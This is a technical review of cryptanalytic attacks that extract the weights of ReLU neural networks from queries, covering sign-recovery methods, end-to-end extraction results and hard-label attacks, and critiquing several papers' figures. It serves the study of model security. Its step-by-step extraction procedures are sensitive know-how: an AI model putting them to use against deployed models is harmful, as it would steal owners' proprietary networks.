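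| 0.55 | 65% | 92% |
| 0.60 | 79% | 99.8% |
| 0.70 | 95% | almost always |

(The last column counts a tie as half right.)

If many neurons had p near 0.6, going from 15 to 200 votes would raise their share of correct signs from 79% to almost 100%. Foerster and colleagues saw no such rise. Most neurons must have a much higher p, so 15 votes are enough, and most of the others must be close to ½ or below it. The average can also stay flat because neurons just above ½ improve with more votes while those just below get worse.

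Canales-Martínez and colleagues claim that testing more critical points would fix their ten wrong signs. That could be true of a neuron with p slightly above ½, and the neuron whose wrong sign won by 105 votes to 95 might be one. But making the majority right about 98% of the time takes roughly 1/(p − ½)² votes, which is 100 for p = 0.6 and 2,500 for p = 0.52. If p is below ½, extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

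### Easy and hard neurons

Foerster and colleagues call a neuron hard if its confidence level after 15 votes is between 0.5 and 0.6, which means the votes split 8 to 7 or 9 to 6. They call the other neurons easy and accept the majority sign for them. They collect no more votes on the hard ones.

They attribute hard neurons to being crowded by neighbours with similar weights. In their 784-32^(8)-1 digit classifier, they moved two neurons that were already hard. Adding random noise to the neurons' weights took them away from their neighbours and made the votes confidently right, while shifting them towards the midpoint of the nearest neighbours made the votes confidently wrong.

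So moving a neuron can take p from well below ½ to well above it. The neuron counts as hard only when p is near ½ and the votes are nearly even. A neuron even closer to its neighbours can count as easy, although its votes are more misleading.

A close neighbour can make either a wrong or a correct vote more likely, so closeness alone does not explain the wrong votes. Because both neurons were already hard, the neighbours that mattered probably had output coefficients of the opposite sign.

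Crowding would also explain where the errors occurred. Foerster and colleagues counted wrong signs in digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers with layers of 4 to 256 neurons. The digit classifiers with two hidden layers had more errors than those with eight. Errors also became more common where widening the layers hardly improved accuracy, presumably because the extra neurons duplicated existing ones.

Among the networks with eight hidden layers, a digit classifier with 256 neurons per layer had the most wrong signs, ten. Foerster and colleagues set it aside as wider than its task requires, and found no more than four wrong signs in any of the remaining 13 networks. They expect real networks to behave like these 13, but this depends on owners not making the layers wider than necessary.

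### The cost of a wrong sign

To test the effect of a few sign errors, Foerster and colleagues reversed the signs of hard neurons in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, then compared the altered network's predictions with the original's.

| Signs reversed in one layer | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% |
| 5 | 55% to 68% |
| 28 | 26.8% |

(Their text says the neurons were in layer two, but the caption of the corresponding graph says layer three.)

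These figures understate the problem for an attacker, because all the other layers kept their true weights. In a real extraction, one wrong sign prevents the attacker from recovering the next layer's signatures, so the attacker would have no complete copy to test.

Foerster and colleagues conclude that earlier sign recovery methods may not have been accurate enough to extract one layer after another. This is a fair criticism of the wiggle, but SOE made no errors in the layers where Canales-Martínez and colleagues used it.

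### Settling the hard signs

Since more votes do not help, Foerster and colleagues leave the signs of the hard neurons undecided until the next layer. With x hard neurons, the attacker starts 2^x extractions of the next layer, one for each combination of signs, so five hard neurons would mean 32 extractions. Only the extraction with the right signs should finish without an error.

The errors show up, at the latest, when the attacker recovers the next layer's signs. A wrong sign in the previous layer makes all the new signatures wrong, and the attacker uses these signatures to search for critical points. The search then keeps returning points where no neuron switches, and the attack discards them. If this happens more than 10 to 20 times for one neuron, its signature is almost certainly wrong. Each attempt takes five queries, so the attacker detects the error after about 100 queries.

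The test also helps locate the mistake. If all the signatures fail, the previous layer probably has a wrong sign. If only one or two fail, the error is more likely in the signature step, and the attacker can rerun it for those neurons.

This brings back the exponential search, but only over the hard neurons. Foerster and colleagues consider up to ten of them per layer manageable, which means at most 1,024 extractions. If the number of hard neurons grew in proportion to the layer's width, the number of extractions would grow exponentially with the width. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that sign recovery was not yet polynomial-time for many networks.

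Each guess also takes more work than in 2020. Carlini and colleagues collected critical points once and then tested all the sign combinations against them offline. Here, every combination requires its own signature extraction with its own queries. The extractions could share the random search for critical points but not the targeted search for missing weights. Repeating an eight-minute extraction for all 1,024 combinations would take almost six days of computing. In principle, the attacker could instead test the hard neurons' signs with the offline method from 2020.

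The number of combinations depends on how many neurons count as hard, and usually more neurons count as hard than have wrong signs. When Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own on a 784-8^(8)-1 network, they set the threshold at 0.75, so the search included three to five of the eight neurons in each of layers three to eight. They attribute this threshold to Foerster and colleagues, but Foerster and colleagues search only below 0.6. A lower threshold makes the search smaller but misses more errors.

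In four of the 13 networks, Foerster and colleagues found one wrong sign outside the hard group. The search then fails because every combination it tries includes that wrong sign. They recommend taking another 15 votes. Such a neuron's sign typically changes after these votes, and the attacker can then add the neuron to the group.

This works if the first result was bad luck. If a neuron's votes are equally likely to be right or wrong, there is about a 30% chance that they split more unevenly than 9 to 6 either way, and a second round reverses the neuron's sign half the time. But if only 30% of its votes are right, a second round gives the same wrong sign 95% of the time. The neurons that Foerster and colleagues moved close to their neighbours had this kind of consistent error. Tang and colleagues met a similar problem in the hard-label setting, where covering every error in one layer of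 64 neurons would have required 2^45 combinations.

Foerster and colleagues did not implement the parallel search. Their program extracts one layer at a time and assumes that the earlier layers are correct, so it never has to handle a wrong sign from one of them. Their method for settling hard neurons is therefore a proposal based on their observations of single layers.

### Changes to the signature step

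Foerster and colleagues also sped up the signature step, in which the attacker merges partial signatures from different critical points. The original program kept searching at random until it had at least three critical points for every neuron. By then it had collected many points for neurons whose boundaries are easy to find, and it compared all of them again in each round.

The new version discards points for neurons whose signatures are already complete and points that only repeat known weights. It also tracks which weights are missing and searches for points that reveal them. In the second layer of a random-data network with 128 neurons per layer, discarding the duplicates made the step 1.3 times faster on average. In a digit classifier with 64 neurons per layer, the step was twice as fast, and the number of queries fell by a factor of 1.2.

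Recovered signatures normally have errors of about 10^−8 to 10^−10, close to the precision of 32-bit numbers. The 2020 attack then refines them towards the 64-bit limit of about 10^−15. This refinement failed on digit classifiers until Foerster and colleagues repaired it. The repaired version took about 23 seconds per neuron in a layer of eight, 33 times as long as recovering the signature.

They found that the wiggle doesn't need the refinement. Rounding the recovered weights to 32 or even 16 bits hardly affected the accuracy of the signs, although 16-bit weights caused more failed attempts and made the attack slower. The target network still has to compute its outputs with 64 bits.

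The attacker can also start on the next layer with unrefined weights, but this loses about one decimal digit of accuracy. In one network that classifies digits, the next layer's errors were 10^−6 to 10^−8, compared with 10^−7 to 10^−9 after refinement. Losing a digit of accuracy at every layer would eventually stop the attack, so Foerster and colleagues suggest refining each layer while extracting the next.

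### The speed-ups and their baselines

In the proceedings, Foerster and colleagues write in the abstract that sign recovery became "up to 14.8 times" faster, but they give 16.40 in the full text and repeat the higher figure on their conference slide. Both figures compare the JAX program's time with 15 votes to its time with 200, on the second layer of networks trained on random data. The 14.8 figure comes from a 30-15^(2)-1 network, where the time fell from 2.37 to 0.16 seconds, and the 16.40 figure comes from a 10-5^(2)-1 network, where it fell from 0.82 to 0.05 seconds.

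A time of 0.05 seconds, rounded to two decimals, is too imprecise to support a ratio of 16.40. Reducing the votes from 200 to 15 should by itself make the wiggle 13.3 times faster, and the speedups for the ten networks in the comparison range from 11.3 to 16.4, so almost all of the gain comes from taking fewer votes.

The gain over the 2020 search is far larger. For a layer of 30 neurons, Foerster and colleagues list 5.4 million seconds (about two months) for the search, 6.5 seconds for 200 votes, and half a second for 15 votes.

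The whole extraction became only about 1.2 times faster for most of these networks, because recovering signs had already stopped taking most of the time. The largest speedup was 2.52 times, in a network where the signature step happened to take less than half as long as before. Foerster and colleagues also report a 6.6-times speedup, but this compares an old attack with the precision refinement to a new one without it.

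In the abstract, they report the largest practical test, in which extracting a digit classifier with two hidden layers took 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 before. The times are averages over four runs.

| | Earlier methods combined | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 138 min, 9.3 million queries | 90 min, 5.2 million queries |
| Second hidden layer | 12 min, 4.6 million queries | 8 min, 3.0 million queries |
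| Output layer | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s |

Neither total includes the precision refinement. Both come from separate runs in which the earlier layers were already correct, so they leave out the time an attacker would spend finding and repairing mistakes. Adding up these runs doesn't amount to an end-to-end attack, although *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* describes the work as one.

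The network's reported size also appears to be wrong. Foerster and colleagues report 16,721 parameters for the architecture 784-64^(2)-1, but that architecture has 54,465. Their total is the sum of 12,560, 4,096 and 65. A network with 16 neurons per layer has 12,560 parameters in its first layer, so they probably copied that figure from the wrong network.

SOE should also be able to recover this network's signs without any votes, but for the second hidden layer it needs an input calculated to make all 64 first-layer neurons active. At an ordinary input, about half of them are inactive, which leaves too few degrees of freedom for a layer of 64. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well the wiggle would work in networks that need it.

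### Comparing attacks fairly

Foerster and colleagues argue that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons. Researchers had compared networks that differed in training data, size, depth, or random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices).

Recovering the second layer's signatures took an average of 135 seconds in a 784-64^(2)-1 network trained on random data, and 496 seconds in a digit classifier with the same architecture. Digit classifiers have more weights near zero and more neurons that are rarely active, which makes critical points harder to find. But more signs were correct in networks trained on digits or photographs than in those trained on random data.

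A second digit classifier, which differed only in its training seed, took 4,650 seconds, more than nine times as long as the first. The attacker's random choices also affect both running time and accuracy. For the second layer of a 784-16^(3)-1 classifier, one run took 54 seconds and got every neuron right. Three others took more than 1,000 seconds each and got four, five and ten of the 16 neurons wrong.

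With differences this large, a single run can make a method look much better or worse than it is. Foerster and colleagues recommend reporting the training data and method, the network's size and depth, the layer attacked, several random seeds, the hardware, the software library, the time and the number of queries. Changing the library gave them a 41-fold gain, which is why it should be reported too.

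### The fourth layer

With 15 votes per neuron, recovering signs takes a tiny fraction of the total time. Foerster and colleagues report a share as low as 0.002% for larger networks, though one of their measurements is even lower. The table shows their results for digit classifiers with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, without the precision refinement.

| Hidden layers in the network | Layer attacked | Signatures | Signs |
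|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 19 s | 0.67 s |
| 3 | 2 | 1,854 s | 0.96 s |
| 3 | 3 | about 69,000 s | 0.54 s |
| 8 | 1 | about 10,000 s | 63 s |
| 8 | 2 | 470 s | 0.67 s |
| 8 | 4 | 6 of 16 after 36 hours | not reached |
| 8 | 8 | 0 of 16 after 36 hours | not reached |

In the third layer of the three-layer network, recovering the signatures took about 19 hours and recovering the signs took about half a second, less than 0.001% of the total. Sign recovery took a larger share of the time in networks trained on random data, for example about 4% in the second layer of 784-128^(2)-1.

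The attack on the fourth layer failed even though the program had the correct weights of the first three, so errors carried over from earlier layers can't explain the failure. The layer has only 16 neurons, so even the 2020 search would need at most 2^16 = 65,536 guesses to find their signs, but that search requires the signatures first.

The deepest digit classifier whose hidden layers Foerster and colleagues report recovering had three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and they recovered the layers in separate runs. These results don't support the broader claim on their conference slide that an attacker can extract networks with up to about four hidden layers of fewer than 256 neurons. The slide also suggests that small models used in healthcare are at risk.

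They attribute the slow progress to the difficulty of finding critical points that together activate every neuron in the previous layer. Liu and colleagues later identified the loss of rank in deep layers as a more basic problem and found a way to fix it.

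## Combining equations and votes: the end-to-end attack of 2026

SOE gives no wrong signs, but it needs as many independent equations as the layer has neurons. The neuron wiggle can work with fewer, but it usually gets a few signs wrong, and one wrong sign stops the attack at the next layer. Liu and colleagues combine the two methods, using the wiggle's votes for the neurons where the votes are clearest and linear equations for the rest.

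Liu and colleagues also repaired the signature step, which had failed at the fourth layer even when the attacker was given the first three. With both the signature and sign steps working, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone. The 2025 version of their paper dealt only with signatures. In the February 2026 revision, they add the sign step and describe the combined attack as the first end-to-end extraction that runs in polynomial time.

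### Removing unknowns with votes

In SOE, the attacker solves for a list c with one entry per neuron, where inactive neurons have entries of zero. If a layer has d neurons but the equations around the chosen input x have rank m < d, infinitely many lists satisfy them. An attacker who knows that a neuron is inactive at x can set its entry to zero, which removes one unknown. After d − m of these removals, there are as many independent equations as unknowns.

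The wiggle supplies this knowledge. Once the votes have determined a neuron's sign, the attacker can compute its value at x, and a negative value means the neuron is inactive. Knowing that a neuron is active doesn't help, because its entry could then be any nonzero number.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the wiggle on every neuron in the layer and note the confidence levels.
2. Choose an input x and set up the SOE equations there.
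3. Take the neurons that are inactive at x according to their votes. Remove the unknown of the most confident one, then of the next, until the remaining unknowns have a unique solution.
4. Solve for the remaining unknowns and work out the signs as in plain SOE.

The removed neurons keep their voted signs. All the others get their signs from the equations, even if the votes gave a different sign. Only the votes for the removed neurons therefore affect the result, and the lowest confidence level among them is a measure of how risky the result is.

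The method needs an input at which at least d − m neurons are inactive. In the deeper layers of the 3072-256^(8)-10 network, the rank averages about 68, so about 188 of the 256 neurons would have to be inactive, far more than at a typical input. The attacker must find either an unusual input or more equations. Liu and colleagues say they easily found suitable inputs for all their networks by running random points through the layers they had already extracted.

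### A system with one equation too few

The example with three hidden neurons and two inputs had this problem. The attacker's recovered versions are

p = x₁ − ½x₂ + ½, q = x₁ + x₂ − 4 and r = x₂ − 1,

with the values 2.5, 1 and 1 at the input (3, 2). In reality, only the first neuron is active there. The two available equations are

c₁ + c₂ = 6 and −½c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = −3,

which have more than one solution.

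Suppose nearly all the votes indicate that r has the wrong sign. The real neuron's value at (3, 2) is then negative, so the neuron is inactive and c₃ is zero. The equations now have the single solution c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 0, which determines the other two signs. The first neuron is active and p is positive, so the attacker keeps p. The second is inactive although q is positive, so the attacker reverses q.

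An unreliable vote does as much damage. If the votes wrongly indicate that p has the wrong sign, the attacker treats the first neuron as inactive and sets c₁ to zero. The solution becomes c₂ = 6 and c₃ = −9, so the other two neurons appear active. The attacker therefore keeps q and r and gets all three signs wrong. According to Tang and colleagues, the combination fails when the votes mark an active neuron as inactive with high confidence and the attacker removes an unknown that isn't zero.

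The equations don't reveal a wrong removal, because two independent equations in two unknowns always have a solution. Removing one more neuron than necessary would provide a check. An attacker who correctly removes q and r is left with c₁ = 6 and −½c₁ = −3, which agree. Removing p and r instead gives c₂ = 6 and c₂ = −3, which contradict each other. But each extra removal relies on a less certain vote, and Liu and colleagues stop as soon as the solution is unique. A mistake would then show up only when the next layer's signatures fail.

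A wrong vote that makes an inactive neuron look active does no harm, because the attacker leaves that neuron's unknown in the system, and solving the system corrects the neuron's sign.

### Borrowing equations from other regions

The attacker can also raise the rank by combining equations from inputs that activate different neurons in the earlier layers but the same ones from the target layer onwards. These equations have the same unknowns because the list c depends only on which neurons are active in the target layer and the layers after it. The earlier layers determine which directions the attacker can reach. Liu and colleagues call this technique an extension of SOE.

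The two-layer network that showed why Freeze fails can illustrate this. Its first layer outputs h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The second-layer neurons have the values 3h₁ + h₂ − 5 and h₁ − h₂ + 2, and suppose that they enter the output with weights 1 and 2. The attacker has recovered

p = 3h₁ + h₂ − 5 and q = −h₁ + h₂ − 2,

so p has the right sign and q the wrong one.

At (−1, 2), h₁ is stuck at zero. A step of 0.1 along x₁ raises h₂ by 0.1 and therefore p and q by 0.1 each, while the output falls from 2 to 1.8. After division by 0.1, this gives

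c₁ + c₂ = −2.

Any other small step from this input only repeats the equation. At (−1, −2), h₂ is the one stuck at zero. The same step raises h₁ by 0.2, which raises p by 0.6 and lowers q by 0.2, and the output goes from 6 to 6.4. After division by 0.2, this gives

3c₁ − c₂ = 2.

Together the equations give c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −2, so the first neuron is inactive and the second is active. At (−1, 2), p is −4, as it should be for an inactive neuron. But q is −1 although its neuron is active, so the attacker reverses the sign of q. The attacker needed both inputs to determine the signs, but no votes.

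They could combine the two inputs because only first-layer neurons change state along the straight line between them, at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). To find such lines in larger networks, Liu and colleagues run a random line through the input space and locate the kinks along it. For every kink that comes from an extracted layer, they can compute which neuron caused it. They then choose a stretch that contains as many of these known kinks as possible and no others, so every neuron from the target layer onwards stays in the same state. From the middle of the stretch, they search in random directions for more known kinks, since each one leads into a region with different equations.

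The rank of the combined system is at least the highest rank of any single region and at most the sum of the regions' ranks. Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the exact rank, which adds and subtracts the overlaps between regions, as one does when counting overlapping sets. The formula holds for two regions but not generally for three. If three regions each provided one equation and the equations lay in the same plane, the formula could give a rank of three when the true rank is two. The attack doesn't depend on the formula, because the attacker can compute the rank of the combined system directly.

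### Where to solve the equations

Liu and colleagues propose two strategies for choosing the input. In the confidence strategy, the attacker tests many random inputs, finds the least confident vote each would require, and picks the input where that vote is most confident. The attacker then extends the system around that input. This strategy works best in early layers, where the rank is still high.

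In the extension strategy, the attacker first looks for large regions where c stays the same, extends the system there, and uses votes only for the rank that is still missing. This works best in deep layers because fewer layers follow them, so fewer boundaries cut the input space into pieces with different c.

Both strategies gave similar results. The attacker can run both on each layer and keep the result that relies on the more confident votes.

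### Tests with the earlier layers supplied

Liu and colleagues first tested the sign step by itself, using the correct weights for all preceding layers. In layers two to eight of the 784-8^(8)-1 digit classifier, the wiggle got 12 signs wrong across five of the seven layers, while the combination got every sign right. In layers four, five and eight, the extended equations reached full rank, so the attacker needed no votes. In layers three, six and seven, the lowest confidence levels among the votes used were 0.81, 0.75 and 1, respectively.

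They then turned to the 3072-256^(8)-10 network from the 2024 demonstration. They limited the search to a million critical points in total because some of the network's neurons switch so rarely that finding 200 critical points for each would have taken too many queries. The table shows the least confident vote each method relied on.

| Hidden layer | Wiggle alone | Confidence strategy | Extension strategy |
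|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Wrong signs in total | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The wiggle's 15 errors were in layers five, seven and eight. Without the borrowed equations, the extension strategy would have failed in layers five, six and eight, because too few neurons were inactive at the chosen input to make up for the missing rank.

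Liu and colleagues say the signs are recovered "with high confidence", which is generous for the middle layers. A level of 0.56 is close to an even split, and one of the wrong signs in the 2024 experiments had a slightly higher level. An attacker who uses the better strategy for each layer never has to rely on a vote below 0.64, but that is still under the 0.75 that Liu and colleagues treat as the minimum for trusting a vote. The method has to be right about every neuron it removes, and nothing guarantees that. Its success in all seven layers of this network is good evidence, but from only one network.

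### Getting signatures out of deep layers

None of this is any use without signatures. Liu and colleagues found two reasons why the 2020 signature step breaks down in deep networks.

The main problem is the loss of rank. To find a neuron's weights at a critical point, the attacker needs at least as many independent directions as active neurons in the previous layer. If some earlier layer has only two active neurons and the previous layer has three, the equations leave one weight undetermined. The original method then returns an arbitrary solution, which is almost always wrong. In the fourth layer of the 784-8^(8)-1 network, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique solution.

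The repair is to keep the whole set of possible solutions and combine it with the set from another critical point of the same neuron. Suppose that the true weights are (1, 2, 3). At one critical point, the attacker learns only that

w₁ + w₃ = 2w₂,

and at another only that

w₁ + w₂ = w₃.

Each equation describes a plane of possible weights. The planes meet in the line of multiples of (1, 2, 3), which is the signature.

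However, two different planes through the origin always meet in a line, even if the critical points belong to different neurons. The attacker therefore can't trust this result. Liu and colleagues accept an intersection only if it would be very unlikely to exist by chance. If the equations at the two points leave k and l directions undetermined, the number of previous-layer neurons active at both points must be greater than

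1 + k + l.

In the example, k and l are both 1, so three shared neurons are too few and four would be enough. With this rule, the attack could use at least 90% of the fourth layer's critical points. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) adapt the same idea to an attack that compares the slopes of all the network's outputs. They consider missing rank more serious than gaps in signatures, because it can make a neuron impossible to recover.

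The other reason is that kinks from deeper layers can pass for kinks of the target layer. Carlini and colleagues had thought it extremely unlikely that such kinks would produce matching signatures, so they accepted any signature supported by more than two critical points. But matches do occur if the same neurons are active in the layers between. Suppose that two target-layer neurons have the values 3h₁ + h₂ − 5 and h₁ − h₂ + 2, and that a neuron in the next layer subtracts twice the second from the first and adds 1. Wherever both are active, its value is

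h₁ + 3h₂ − 8.

Its critical points there all give the same signature, (1, 3), and the attacker would add a nonexistent neuron to the target layer.

Liu and colleagues remove these false neurons in two stages. First they run the bend test from 2020 on every critical point, checking about 100 places where the neuron's surface should meet known boundaries. Carlini and colleagues had used this test only in the later, targeted search. Some critical points from deeper layers pass the test, so Liu and colleagues then examine the assembled signatures. They reject signatures that have few supporting critical points or that also match many points already identified as coming from deeper layers.

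False neurons are mainly a problem in narrow networks. In wide ones, so many boundaries divide the input space that two kinks rarely share the same active neurons in between. When Liu and colleagues used 100,000 critical points to attack the fourth layer of a 784-256^(16)-1 network, 189 signatures had support from more than two points, and only three of those were false. The obstacle at this width is the time needed to intersect the solution sets, which grows at least quadratically with the number of critical points.

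The repairs made a large difference on the 784-16^(8)-1 architecture, where an earlier attack had given up on the fourth layer after 36 hours. Given the first three layers, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.6% of the fourth layer's effective weights in 40 minutes. (A weight is effective if some input in the region under attack activates both of the neurons it connects. Other weights never influence the output there.)

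### Two networks extracted from queries alone

For the end-to-end tests, Liu and colleagues used each extracted layer, with its errors, to attack the next. They ran everything on one desktop processor and collected 3,000 critical points per layer, or 500 for the first layer. The inputs came from a box in which every coordinate lies between −1,000 and 1,000. As in 2020, the attacker knows the architecture. (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* reports end-to-end attacks without this knowledge on small networks, including three from the 2020 paper.)

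They extracted two networks completely. The shares in the table are calculated from the times and queries above them.

| | 3072-8^(8)-10 | 784-8^(8)-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10 | handwritten digits |
| Time for signatures | 19 h 18 min | 1 h 43 min |
| Time for signs | 12 min 36 s | 4 min 2 s |
| Signs' share of the time | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Queries for signatures | 2^29.42 | 2^27.44 |
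| Queries for signs | 2^27.68 | 2^26.77 |
| Signs' share of the queries | 23% | 39% |
| Effective weights recovered | 99.90% | 99.68% |
| Coverage | 73.47% | 74.82% |

Liu and colleagues introduce a measure called coverage, which is the proportion of inputs in the box for which the copy has every weight that matters. A weight matters at an input if it connects two neurons that are active there. They estimate coverage by running many random inputs through the network.

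Coverage can be low even when the attack recovers almost all the weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, about 98% of the weights are in the first layer, where recovery is easy, so the 99.90% figure mostly reflects that layer. In layers three to eight, the attack recovered between 90% and 95% of the effective weights. One missing weight in layer four affects 23% of all inputs and accounts for most of the lost coverage.

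More queries would probably have found that weight, but some weights can't be recovered with any number of queries. The attacker learns about a neuron's weights only at its critical points. If a previous-layer neuron is inactive at all of them, the weight between the two has no effect there, although both neurons may be active elsewhere. One such weight in layer seven of the digit classifier matters for 11% of inputs. In a test with the earlier layers supplied, doubling the number of critical points raised this network's coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%.

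The copies are accurate on the covered inputs. The CIFAR-10 copy's output has a relative error of at most 3.64 × 10^−4 on at least 74% of the inputs in the box. For the digit classifier, the error is at most 2.96 × 10^−5 on at least 75% of inputs. These bounds rise steeply if they have to include more inputs. The 2020 attack gave a stronger guarantee for its shallow digit classifier, because its error bound held for every input in its much smaller cube.

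Liu and colleagues made the box large so that nearly all the neurons would switch somewhere inside it, and 60 of the 64 hidden neurons in the CIFAR-10 network do. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 occupy only a tiny part of such a box, so the copy's coverage on images could be higher or lower than 73%.

Both networks are very narrow. A layer of eight neurons has only 2^8 = 256 sign combinations, so even the 2020 search would have found the signs quickly. The end-to-end results show that the signature step can now supply what sign recovery needs through eight layers, and that the sign step tolerates the errors of a real extraction. But the evidence that the sign step can replace the search in a layer of 256 neurons still comes from the test in which the researchers supplied the earlier layers.

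### Little time but many queries

Recovering the signs took 1% to 4% of the time but 23% to 39% of the queries, because the signature step spends much of its time on calculations that need no queries, such as intersecting solution sets. On the CIFAR-10 network, the signature step made about 10,000 queries per second, while the sign step made about 280,000.

Most of the sign queries seem to go into the votes. In the end-to-end attack on the digit classifier, the layers that relied on votes in the earlier test (three, six and seven) account for 93% of the sign queries and 93% of the time spent on signs. Layer five, where the equations were enough, took about 53,000 queries and 1.3 seconds, compared with 47 million queries and 84 seconds for layer seven.

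Recovering the signs takes almost no computing time if the attacker has a copy of the network on their own machine, but the number of queries may matter more if they have to query a remote service. At 1,000 queries per second, the CIFAR-10 extraction would take almost 11 days, including two and a half days for the signs.

Sign recovery may take up an even larger share of the queries in wider networks. In a digit classifier with 16 neurons per layer, it accounted for more than half of all queries in the first six layers.

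### Rounding error at the seventh layer

That classifier, 784-16^(8)-1, is the network that Liu and colleagues could not extract completely. At layer seven, their attack recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures, and these were too imprecise to determine the signs. Without the signs, it could not go on to layer eight.

When given exact weights for all the preceding layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer beyond the third, including the eighth. In the end-to-end run, which used extracted weights instead, the proportion fell to 92% in layer five, 90% in layer six and 76% in layer seven. Errors in the extracted weights caused this drop by making the equations for each further layer less accurate. Liu and colleagues name floating-point error as the main limit on the end-to-end attack.

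They had already taken steps to reduce it. Foerster and colleagues had advised against refining the weights because finding more critical points took so long. Liu and colleagues collect enough points at the start to refine each layer without a new search. They also avoid critical points where the output bends only slightly, because there a small error in the measured slopes causes a large error in the calculated position of the kink.

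The attack also rescales its equations, because large differences between the unknown factors in the signatures magnify rounding errors when the attacker solves the next layer's equations, though they would be harmless in exact arithmetic. In one layer of the 784-8^(8)-1 network, the largest factor was almost 300 times the smallest. Rescaling made the partial signatures in layer three about ten times more precise, and the proportion of critical points that the attack could merge into signatures rose from 89% to 96%.

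Abad and colleagues suggest using all of a network's outputs to improve precision further. When a neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change, and each change contains the same weights multiplied by a different factor. Averaging across outputs reduces the rounding errors and gives a more accurate signature without extra queries. In their tests, the improvement was clearest for networks that compute in 32-bit arithmetic. The method can't help with single-output networks, such as the one on which the attack failed at layer seven, because they have no other outputs to average over.

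## Recovering signs when the network returns only a label

The attacks on raw outputs all subtract one output value from another. In the hard-label setting, the network returns only the class with the highest score, such as "dog" or "car", so the attacker can't compute these differences. The neuron wiggle needs them to compare the sizes of two output changes, and SOE needs them for its equations.

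Most kinks also disappear from view. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose values before the ReLU are

u = x₁ − 1 and v = x₁ + 3x₂.

The difference between the scores of its two classes, A and B, is

D = 3·ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) − 4,

and the network answers A if D is positive and B otherwise. The first neuron switches at (1, 5), which changes the slope of D. But D is 12 there, so every nearby input gets the label A and the attacker notices nothing.

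The attacker can find only the decision boundary, where the label changes and D is zero. To the left of x₁ = 1, this boundary is the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 4, and to the right it is 4x₁ + 3x₂ = 7. The two lines meet at (1, 1), so the boundary bends where the first neuron switches.

A dual point is an input, like (1, 1), that lies on both the decision boundary and the boundary of a neuron. Dual points are a tiny fraction of a neuron's critical points, but they are the ones an attacker can find from labels.

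### Finding the bends

Carlini, Chávez-Saab, Hambitzer, Rodríguez-Henríquez and Shamir recover both signatures and signs from dual points in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, released in October 2024 and presented at EUROCRYPT 2025. Yi Chen and others had already presented an attack on label-only networks at ASIACRYPT 2024, but it searched all sign combinations and handled networks with at most four hidden neurons.

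The attacker finds a dual point in four steps:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the interval between them until it closes in on the decision boundary.
2. Move a little way off in a random direction and find the boundary again. The line through the two boundary points runs along a flat piece of the boundary.
3. Follow this line until the boundary turns away from it. The turning point is the dual point.
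4. Find the boundary again just beyond the bend.

The attacker also measures the normal, a vector perpendicular to the flat piece of boundary, on each side of the bend. To do this, the attacker takes a small step off the boundary along one coordinate, then searches along another coordinate for the way back. The ratio of the two steps gives the ratio of two entries of the normal. For a colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, one normal takes 3,071 such searches.

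In the example, the normals are (1, 3) on the left and (4, 3) on the right. The attacker learns only their directions, because doubling all the scores would double both normals without changing any label.

The signature step combines several dual points of the same neuron. As in the raw-output setting, this leaves one unknown sign per neuron.

### Walking to the next bend

Tang and colleagues gave the sign method of the 2025 paper the name Future Toggle. It replaces the size of an output change, which labels hide, with a distance that the attacker can measure. One vote works as follows:

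1. Start at a dual point of the target neuron and compute the input direction that raises the neuron's value fastest, according to its recovered weights.
2. Adjust this direction so that it runs along the decision boundary, and walk until the boundary bends.
3. Compute the values of all neurons in the target layer and the layers before it. If one of them is zero, it caused the bend, so measure the new normal and walk on. Otherwise a neuron in a later layer caused the bend, so stop and record the distance walked.
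4. Do the same in the opposite direction.
5. Vote for the side with the shorter distance as the active side.

On the active side, the target neuron passes changes in its value to later layers, so the values of neurons there should change faster and reach zero sooner. If the target neuron is in the last hidden layer, there is no later ReLU, so the attacker instead walks along the decision boundary until it meets the boundary of another class.

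The estimate behind the neuron wiggle suggests that changes leaving the target layer are about √2 times as large on the active side as on the inactive side. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues measured this ratio using the internal values of a trained network and found that it averaged about 1.2 in the second and third hidden layers.

A ratio of 1.2 produces weak votes, because the distance also depends on how close to zero the later neurons are at the dual point. If bends occur at random along the walk, 1.2 times as often on the active side, then the active side has the shorter distance with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. According to the 2025 paper, the attacker needs about 1,000 votes to be 99% confident of the majority when each vote is right 55% of the time, and about 100 when each is right 65% of the time.

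### The CIFAR-10 test with labels

The test network was a 3072-256^(3)-64-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters. It labelled 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, as did the deeper network of 2024. Future Toggle recovered the signs of all 832 neurons in the network's four hidden layers. The votes for thirteen neurons in the second and third layers were so evenly split that the team repeated them with new dual points.

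Tang and colleagues later reran the method on a network with the same architecture, using ten neurons per layer and 1,000 dual points for each. The last two columns of the table show their results, and the two before them show the original results.

| Hidden layer | Dual points per neuron | Time per neuron | Dual points that gave a vote | Votes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 220 s | 99.7% | 54% |
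| 2 | 1,142 | 1,670 s | 95% | 57% |
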